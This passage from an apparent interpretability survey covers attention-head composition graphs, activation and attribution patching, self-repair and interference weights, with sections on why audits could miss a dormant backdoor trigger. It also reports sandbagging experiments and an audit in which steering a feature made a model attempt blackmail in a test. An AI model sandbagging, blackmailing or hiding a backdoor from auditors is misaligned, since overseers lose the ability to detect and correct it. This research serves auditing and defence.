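For transformers, heads make more natural nodes than neurons do. An earlier head can write something into the residual stream that changes what a later head looks for (its queries), what it matches against (its keys) or what it copies (its values). Elhage and colleagues called these Q-, K- and V-composition. They scored the strength of each as

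C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where W is the earlier head's OV matrix and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. R is the later head's QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, and its OV matrix for V-composition. The score is high when the directions the earlier head writes most strongly line up with those the later head reads most strongly.

The standard example of composition is an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Ada", the head attends to the old "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. This works because a head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it, so the induction head's key at "Lovelace" contains "Ada".

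Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed the score for every eligible pair among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The 9,504 pairs and three kinds of composition give 28,512 possible edges. Of these, 47% were significantly stronger than expected from randomly oriented matrices, so that comparison was little help in choosing edges. Using only the weights, Wang instead kept the 1,051 edges that were exceptionally strong for their kind of composition and for the number of layers between the heads.

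A standard algorithm that searches for high modularity then divided the 133 heads in the graph's main connected part into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. A community of 30 heads contained the model's five strongest induction heads in each of ten runs with different random seeds. If the five had been assigned at random to communities of these sizes, they would all have landed in the same one about once in 440 tries. However, the five heads are not independent, because they all have the same earlier head as their strongest source of K-composition. Wang also identified the induction heads from their attention on repeated text, so naming the community relied on data.

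The map's modularity of 0.283 means little by itself. In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed that random graphs can also have high modularity, because there are so many ways to divide a graph that some division will have high modularity by chance. Their approximate formula gives about 0.27 for a random graph with the map's 133 nodes and 717 links. The formula assumes that all links are equally strong and equally likely, which isn't true of the map, but the result suggests that 0.283 is unremarkable. In *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2018) later proved that the modularity of random graphs falls only with the square root of the average number of links per node, more slowly than the formula assumes.

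### What happened when Wang removed the community

Ablation gives much stronger evidence. Wang showed GPT-2 a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Fixing heads' outputs at their average values destroyed the following shares of this improvement:

| Heads removed | Improvement destroyed | Random heads from the same layers (median) |
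|---|---|---|
| Whole community (30) | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Community without those five (25) | 72.9% | 2.8% |

The clustering therefore found heads that matter for copying but that a search for induction heads had missed. The effects add up to more than 100% because the two sets partly depend on each other.

Wang repeated the test in five more models. GPT-2 medium gave a similarly clear result, but others were harder to interpret. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the improvement, while removing equally large random sets from outside it destroyed 2.9%. But random sets matched by layer had to reuse half of the community's heads, and removing them destroyed 90.5%. In GPT-Neo, removing even random sets from outside the community destroyed 63.5%.

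Wang also used the scores to rank neurons by how strongly they write to GPT-2's induction heads. Removing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5% of the improvement, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Wang then deleted two directions from the residual stream, chosen by pooling the connections of all heads, and this destroyed 82% to 96% of the improvement in six models. In the three Pythia models, however, the deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 8 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so the deletion damaged much more than copying. For these models, Wang also needed activations to choose the directions, so the method doesn't rely on weights alone.

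The map depends on the choice of score. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few dominant directions. Their alternative measures the overlap between the spaces that two heads write to and read from, without weighting directions by strength. The two scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either score. Some of this drop is a selection effect, since a pair can qualify by being extreme on just one score. But a map keeps only the strongest edges, so a different score could produce a different graph and different communities.

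### Graphs of what heads do on particular text

A graph built from activations joins heads that behave similarly on a set of inputs. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded how sharply each head focused its attention on 2,000 examples, clustered heads that tended to focus on the same examples, and then ablated one cluster per test, chosen partly by using existing labels for the heads. All four tests passed in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, but two of them used an artificial copying task that one model got right only 1% of the time. The result on natural text was more convincing. Removing ten heads from OLMo 1B cut its accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random heads slightly improved its loss.

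The same method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Xu first found no structure on natural text, then grouped the examples by which MLPs they used and found a statistically significant cluster of 22 heads, but removing it improved the model's predictions. Heads can be active together because they respond to the same thing, without doing anything useful together.

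Activation graphs do contain some information about which heads are important. *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of the most important heads in a Llama model had an unusually large share of their connections within their own community, compared with 24% of the other heads. Activation graphs can also change while the weights, and therefore any graph built from the weights, stay the same. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found fewer connections within communities when four models were given an incentive to answer questions wrongly than when they answered honestly.

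A cluster from either kind of graph is a set of components to test together, but identifying its function requires other evidence. Wang could identify the function of one of GPT-2's five communities because induction was already known and easy to trigger; the functions of the other four remain unidentified. An auditor looking for a behavior that has not been triggered has no such test. If the auditor ablated the right cluster, this would disrupt whatever else those heads do on ordinary text, but the auditor would not notice the loss of the hidden behavior. A backdoor that uses only a handful of connections might not form a cluster.

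## How do patching and attribution locate a function, and how far do their answers depend on the inputs?

Activation patching compares a model's runs on two similar prompts and looks for the components responsible for the difference in output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The procedure takes three runs:

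1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. Later layers then work from the replaced value.

The usual metric is the logit difference, here the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose this is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The patch has restored

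(0.5 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 0.5,

or half of the gap. Repeating the third run for every head and MLP layer shows which ones matter to the choice between Paris and Rome.

A component's high score may partly reflect the work of earlier components, because its saved activation depends on what the clean run computed before it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run of random words finds only the neuron, since restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds both, because corrupting either one prevents the completion.

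Redundant components give the opposite result. If either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting one does not change the answer, but restoring either one recovers it. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

### Estimating many patches with one gradient

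Exact patching needs a separate run for each component, and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 attention heads. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a component's activation is a in the base run and a′ in the other run, and M is the metric, then

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*).

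The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation, which is not true of a ReLU. Suppose the metric is ReLU(z), with z equal to −1 in one run and 2 in the other.

| Patch | Gradient at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 2 | 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 |
| z from 2 to −1 | 1 | −3 × 1 = −3 | −2 |

The first estimate misses the effect completely, and the second makes it half as large again as it should be.

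Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over points between the two runs. As z moves from −1 to 2, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the change in z, which is 3, gives the correct answer, 2. With five evenly spaced points, starting at −1, the estimate is 1.8.

Researchers often score the connections between components, or edges, instead of the components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. The highest-scoring edges form a circuit, a part of the network that should reproduce the behavior by itself. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined EAP with integrated gradients as EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over mixtures of the clean and corrupted inputs. EAP-IG improved on EAP, but on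 five of six tasks it did not beat a simpler method that averages the gradient at just the clean and corrupted inputs.

Mixing the inputs can introduce a new error, because a component's activation may not change evenly as the input changes. Suppose z stays at −1 for nine tenths of the path and then rises steadily to 2. The gradient is 1 for only a fifteenth of the path, so the estimate is 3 × 1/15 = 0.2 instead of 2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives 2 with enough steps. When they drew new prompts from the same distribution, their method, CEAP, generally found circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG.

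### How close the estimates are

Attribution patching can find the strongest components in a large model very accurately. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared it with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B, on a task of continuing patterns such as AAABAAA. The scores correlated at 0.983, and the two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so attribution patching is good for shortlisting heads but not for ordering the thousands with small effects.

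A correlation can also be high when the estimates are the wrong size, since halving every estimate would not change it. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

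| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% |

The correction adds a term for curvature:

effect ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is a′ − a, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. An extra backward pass gives the new term without computing the whole matrix. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinearities in the layers after the patched component, so earlier corrections based on the component's own curvature didn't work well. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4 by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, when exact patching ranked it 7th. The correction moved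 it up to 12th.

The correction hardly helped with factual recall, and a single step made the Pythia estimates much worse. It would also fail for the ReLU at −1, where the second derivative is zero as well. Taking several steps would help there, because the later steps start where the unit is active. Analysts can use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then check it with exact patching.

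Another approach is to learn the ranking of components. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each component. At each step they choose a random number k, keep roughly the top k components, replace the others' activations with those from a second prompt, and adjust the scores to preserve the original answer. This method leads the circuit-localization track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6; the runner-up scores 1.95. But a circuit that exactly matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components favor the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does. The method is evidently good at finding components that support the answer, but the benchmark score doesn't show that the circuits behave like the model.

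### Choices that change the answer

How a prompt is corrupted can change which layers seem important. A study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL added random noise to the subject's embedding and found that MLP effects peaked in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment and found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower when they replaced the subject with a similar one. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces. On the indirect object task, a head that normally helps appeared harmful under noise.

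The results of patching also depend on the content of the replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda consider swapping "Angela Merkel" for "Joe Biden" in a prompt that asks which country the person leads. Patching would find components that distinguish the two leaders but would miss any that indicate the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

Accuracy is often a poor metric for these experiments. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic, where its accuracy was already 0%, so no ablation could reduce it. On a copying task its accuracy was 99.5%, and an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the correct answer can still change in both cases.

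Ablation also requires a value to replace the activation, commonly zero, a dataset average, or the activation from another prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these choices on one scale, using pairs of true and false statements. For a run on the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 replaces it with the activation from the false statement, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two.

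Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On a scale where these activations are doses of +1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero is the midpoint, a dose of 0. Zero ablation can therefore be a very different intervention on each neuron, and comparing the effects may be weak evidence of which neuron matters more.

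A programming error can completely change the ranking of attention heads. Huang found one while auditing an existing program meant to zero one head at a time. The program zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had already mixed all the heads together. The correct method zeroes the head's values before they reach that matrix. On the copying task, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five lists had no heads in common.

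The corrected ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the examples used to choose the heads and a held-out set. Stability is a useful check, but it might not have exposed the error, because a wrong intervention can produce an equally stable ranking.

Huang also found that, on held-out examples, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. These heads clearly matter, but perhaps not for copying in particular. The gap between their effect on copying and their effect on arithmetic was larger than for random heads, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). Three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on a head in an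 earlier layer. They may do something more general that copying needs.

### Do different prompts use different circuits?

Even exact patching gives different scores on different inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

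The circuits built from such scores vary as well. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the examples and repeated the search, pairs of circuits shared on average 56% of their combined edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%. Different settings could change them far more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some circuits overlapped by only 7% to 9% with a reference circuit for the same task. But many of these circuits were poor explanations. Those for the indirect object task had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples, so their instability isn't surprising.

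Circuits with different edges can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

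Testing whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another is therefore more informative than counting shared edges. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran this test on 136 pairs of prompt sets, each pair containing two variants of the same task. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

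For example, one task lists the contents of several boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item recovered 93% of the model's logit difference on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Such a failure to transfer is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a difference between the circuits' edges would be.

Pooling prompts from different tasks can hide how much a circuit depends on its inputs. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic and box questions in equal numbers and found a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that recovered 92% of the logit difference on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −17% on boxes, so the two tasks evidently don't share a single mechanism, and the mixed circuit contained parts for each.

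The evidence on grammar is less clear. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible because nobody can test every template. Their evidence is mainly the overlap between circuits, which Makou and colleagues showed can be misleading, although that study changed the tokens rather than the templates.

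*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that transfers much better. It scored 81% to 88% on most altered versions of a template, compared with 83% on the original, but it didn't transfer when an adverb came before the verb. Such an exception is hard to predict without testing.

### Components that compensate for one another

Removing an important component can have little effect because later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this *The Hydra Effect* after finding that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads across the full range of pretraining text, although the compensation was noisy and incomplete.

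In the indirect object task, for example, three main heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing one head at a time therefore understates the importance of both groups.

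Gong and colleagues also proved by construction that a fully dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effects as an irrelevant component while the model is intact. Any score based on those measurements must rate the two equally, even though the backup becomes important when the main component fails.

Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect twice, before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution score from the intact model. However, the analyst must already know which heads to remove. When they removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is worse than chance.

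Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components are often already active in the intact model. They think a later component counteracts an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one reduces this effect. They tested this by varying the signal's strength instead of only removing it. The response of a backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump, but the responses were nearly linear. Of 81 neurons and other directions in four models, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. The same pattern appeared in seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the indirect object task.

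If they are right, many backups are easier to find than Gong and colleagues' proof might suggest. A component that opposes the answer has a negative effect in the intact model, so an analyst could find it by checking negative scores as well as positive ones. The weights also help, because the alignment between the earlier component's output weights and the later one's input weights correlated with the strength of the response (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). The alignment doesn't show whether the later component opposes or reinforces the signal, so the analyst still has to run the model to find out.

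### When the activation is the same in both runs

Patching gives a component an effect of zero if its activation is the same in both runs, as with h2 and h3 in the five-input network, regardless of what the component could do on other inputs. Attribution patching also gives zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation, a′ − a.

Zero ablation can find a component that is equally active on both prompts, such as one establishing that the answer is a country. But if the component is inactive, zero ablation has no effect because it replaces zero with zero. Mean ablation also has no effect if the component is inactive throughout the dataset used for the average. Better gradients and more prompts of the same kind don't help, since the activation still never changes.

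An analyst could force a component to be active and watch the output. In the five-input network, setting h2 to 1 would change the output by 5, and setting h3 to 1 would change it by 8, even though no valid input sets h3 to 1. This experiment shows what a component would do if it were active, but not whether any input can activate it.

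## Why can a large connection do nothing on real text?

Many large virtual weights serve no purpose. They are side effects of fitting many connections through a residual stream with few dimensions. An auditor might still turn to virtual weights because patching misses components that stay inactive, while virtual weights exist whether or not the model has used them on any text.

### Weight superposition

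Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the model scores three possible next tokens by taking the stream's dot product with these vectors, each of length 1:

- "T": (1, 0)
- "E": (0, 1)
- "utions": (0.6, 0.8)

If "T" and "E" often follow the token "IN" in the training text, the model might learn to add (2, 2) to the stream after "IN". This raises the scores of "T" and "E" by 2 each. It also raises the score of "utions" by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, so the largest connection from "IN" is to a token that doesn't often follow it in the training text. Removing this connection would require weakening the two useful ones or moving the tokens' vectors, which would disturb connections from other tokens.

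Real models have more dimensions, but they also have far more connections. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has 16.8 million virtual weights from the current token to the next. If the stream has 256 dimensions, two matrices with a total of 2.1 million numbers determine all of these weights, so the model can't set each one independently. Researchers call this weight superposition. It remains after we multiply the matrices together, unlike the ambiguity from rescaling a neuron, and would remain even if every feature were perfectly interpretable.

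In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the effect in small networks where they knew which connections were useful. In the simplest, 100 features passed through 20 dimensions, and the only useful connections were from each feature to itself. When they trained two networks from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, the network had to reproduce a random table of connections among 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them.

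According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), when features are strongly correlated, a model can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal instead of adding noise. It therefore makes sense to judge a connection by its effect on the model's output, whatever caused the connection.

### A model small enough to list every connection

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has no layer normalization, so multiplying its matrices gives exact virtual weights. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and kept the transcoder's error as a separate correction. Then they wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and next-token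 scores, including those that pass through an attention head. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's original parameter count.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first, and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly highly. Within the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

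### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about a connection. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output, estimated as the divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without it. For a connection that leads directly to a token's score, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² · average of [s² p(1 − p)],

where w is the virtual weight, s is the activation of the source (1 or 0 if the source is a token), and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. They took the average over 537 million tokens of training text. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when the target is almost certain or almost impossible, because a small push then barely changes the probabilities.

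To test a connection into a feature, they recalculated the feature's activation without that connection and traced the change to the output. This also detects connections that keep a feature switched off.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

The numbers below are invented to show how the two measures work. The first target follows its source 20% of the time, and the second never does. Scores are in millionths of a nat, the unit of loss.

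| Connection | Weight | Source active | p when source is active | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 2 | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.2 | 320 | 210 |
| Interference | 3 | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| Never used | 3 | never | – | 0 | 0 |

The interference connection has the larger weight but is about one seven-hundredth as effective. Similarly, in the real case, Turner and colleagues found that the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about three orders of magnitude less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Every time it changed the prediction, it made the prediction worse. The most effective connection from "IN" was to "T", followed by the one to "E".

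### What the measurements showed

Overall, the size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether a connection was helpful or harmful, since both kinds occurred across the whole range. But large weights are sometimes the ones that matter. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These connections are helpful, and sorting them by effectiveness instead of weight gives nearly the same list. Dismissing every large virtual weight as interference would discard a correct explanation of this feature.

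For a feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these harmful connections down the list, but others remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

Large connections can also cancel each other out. One feature activates on newlines in blocks of code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and these two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, which examining either one alone would not reveal. Whether the feature activates depends instead on the input it receives through attention from surrounding code, and on negative weights that stop it from activating on other whitespace.

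Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 connections across the whole model and found that the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. We would expect this because training puts strong pressure on the model to correct a connection that often does damage, and almost none to correct one that barely reaches the output.

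They then removed connections in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Connections removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

In almost every family, removing connections by size did far more damage than using the effectiveness filter. But even after that filter removed 70% of the connections, about 100 million were left to interpret, in a model that started with 2.9 million parameters. Keeping only 1% of the connections seriously damaged the model.

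A better filter probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Most of them contribute very little, so Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping about 2.4% of all connections would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, ignoring interactions between them. That is still 8 million connections, and finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every connection, which takes a lot of computation even in this tiny model. They suspect the problem comes from using tokens and transcoder features as units, which is one motivation for learning components from the parameters themselves.

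### Corrections based on co-activation

For larger models, researchers have used cheaper corrections. While studying Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They adjusted for this by multiplying each virtual weight V by a statistic from the data:

- Expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × average of [source activation, counted only where the target is active]
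- Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) = V × average of [source activation × target activation] / average of [target activation]

Under either formula, a weight of 10 between features that are never active together scores zero, below a weight of 0.1 between features that often are. TWERA also counts places more heavily where the target is strongly active. Neither formula handles suppression well. If a negative connection always keeps its target off, the two features are never active together, so the connection scores zero despite its effect.

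Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that TWERA values often differ substantially from the virtual weights they are based on, so the choice of dataset strongly affects which connections appear important.

Researchers can get better scores when they can measure the loss directly. Arora and colleagues rebuilt the harder toy model, with one change to its training, and tested several methods on it. Their learned ranking and a method that averages gradients were far better than size, ERA or TWERA at finding the useful connections. Keeping only the connections that the learned ranking placed highest gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, because it removed harmful interference. But these methods also learn from examples, and they can't learn what a connection is for from examples on which it has no effect.

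Auditors already use co-activation scores. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two features that both respond to the word "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass, while suppressing the other changed its answer about the hexadecimal code for green. The features' strongest downstream connections under TWERA suggested this difference, although the text that activated them looked much the same.

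The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that affected the answer in each of ten such groups. Adding the downstream connections to the usual descriptions modestly improved the average rank, from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

In an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, downstream connections also singled out one of several features related to desperation. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario. The auditors already had a behavior in mind and a scenario to test it with. If they had been looking for an unknown behavior that their data never triggered, they would have found no co-activation for the connections responsible.

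### Why the same filters would discard a dormant rule

A connection used only for a rare trigger and a connection produced by interference can both be large and have no measurable use on ordinary text, so a filter that removes large but unused connections would remove both. This consequence for audits is an inference, because Turner and colleagues didn't plant a hidden behavior in their model.

In the five-input network, for example, the output weight of the dormant unit h2 has zero effectiveness because h2 is never active on ordinary data. The unit's input weights do too. When only x2 is 1, the total input to h2 is 0, and removing the connection from x2 lowers it to −1, but the ReLU outputs zero either way. All the connections of the dead unit h3 also score zero. The filter would keep only h1 and report no increase in loss, so the auditor would have a simpler network that seemed to explain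 the original perfectly.

A dormant rule might even be among the first things the filter removes. The connection from "IN" to "utions" has a small measurable effect because "IN" appears in the data, but a connection whose source never activates scores exactly zero. In Turner and colleagues' model, about 16 million of the 331 million virtual weights had zero effectiveness over the 537 million tokens. An auditor could inspect those weights instead of discarding them, but their scores would not distinguish a hidden rule from the rest.

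The definition of interference causes the same problem. If interference weights are those that are irrelevant or harmful on the model's data, then a dormant backdoor consists of interference weights. Olah and colleagues also consider defining interference as the gap between a model's actual weights and the ideal ones it would have without compression. A rule that someone deliberately trained into the model would count as real under this definition, but researchers can't compute a large model's ideal weights. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment work can ignore interference weights, though they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny. Even if they are right about true interference, an auditor still needs a way to tell it apart from a dormant rule.

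### Would a different filter keep the rule?

The inference depends on the trigger being absent from the data, and a single appearance might change the result. Suppose a connection has a weight of 2 and its source activates once in 537 million tokens, when the target's probability is 0.5. Its effectiveness would be ½ × 4 × 0.25 / 537 million, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. The cutoff for removing 85% of the connections was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this connection would fall just above it and be kept, along with 50 million others.

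A more reliable backdoor could score lower on this test. If several connections together raised the target's probability to 0.999, removing any one of them would change little, and the same connection would score 250 times lower. A filter that removed only 45% of the connections would discard it.

An auditor could instead keep every connection that could affect the output on some possible input. This filter would keep h2 and discard h3, as the bounds on the toy network did, but it would also keep most interference. Any of the 4,096 tokens can appear in an input, so every connection that starts from a token can be activated, and it has some effect if its target has a probability above zero. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies how attackers can exploit interference in small classifiers, so some of these connections may matter for security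 even though they don't implement a planted rule. The filter would keep the dormant rule, but the auditor would have to find it among millions of accidental connections.

Deliberately unusual inputs fall between these extremes. Suppose an auditor measured effectiveness on 537 million random tokens from the same vocabulary. A particular pair of adjacent tokens would appear about 32 times on average, but a particular sequence of three would have less than a 1% chance of appearing. Random text would also activate many interference connections that ordinary text doesn't. The auditor couldn't use helpfulness to separate these connections from the rule, because random text has no correct next token to predict. More carefully chosen inputs could work better, but only if they included something close enough to the trigger.

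An auditor could also use the agreement between training runs as a test, by retraining the model on the same data with a new random seed. A rule learned from that data should reappear, while interference should mostly change. This would require the original training data, including the examples that planted the rule, and the money to train the model again. Retraining on clean data would be misleading, because the planted rule would disappear just as interference does. The auditor would also have to match the features of the two models.

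Reversing the order of the steps takes less compute. WeightLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method for describing transcoder features, first uses the weights to propose tokens that might activate a feature. It then runs the model on those tokens and keeps the ones that activate the feature. Because the test inputs come from the weights, this could find a single-token trigger that is missing from every dataset, provided the transcoder has a feature for it.

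WeightLens proposes a token only if its connection is a statistical outlier, at least 4 standard deviations from the average in GPT-2. This rule would fail on the connections from "IN" in Turner and colleagues' model. Their sizes follow a roughly normal distribution, so the cutoff would be about six times the median size, but the largest connection is only about three times the median. The rule would correctly discard "utions" but would also discard "T" and "E". WeightLens also can't confirm the tokens that a feature appears to promote. It deliberately drops tokens that activate a feature only in a particular context, so it would miss a trigger made of several ordinary words.

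## When do the two kinds of method point to the same components?

For a single linear layer, ranking directions by their weights gives the same order as measuring them on data if the layer's inputs are spread evenly in all directions. In language models, the inputs are far from evenly spread, and the later layers also affect which components matter.

### The calculation for one linear layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Singular value decomposition splits the output into pieces:

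Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Here vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the matching output direction and σᵢ is the singular value. The output directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared length of the output is the sum of the squares of the coefficients σᵢ(vᵢ·x). Averaging over many inputs gives

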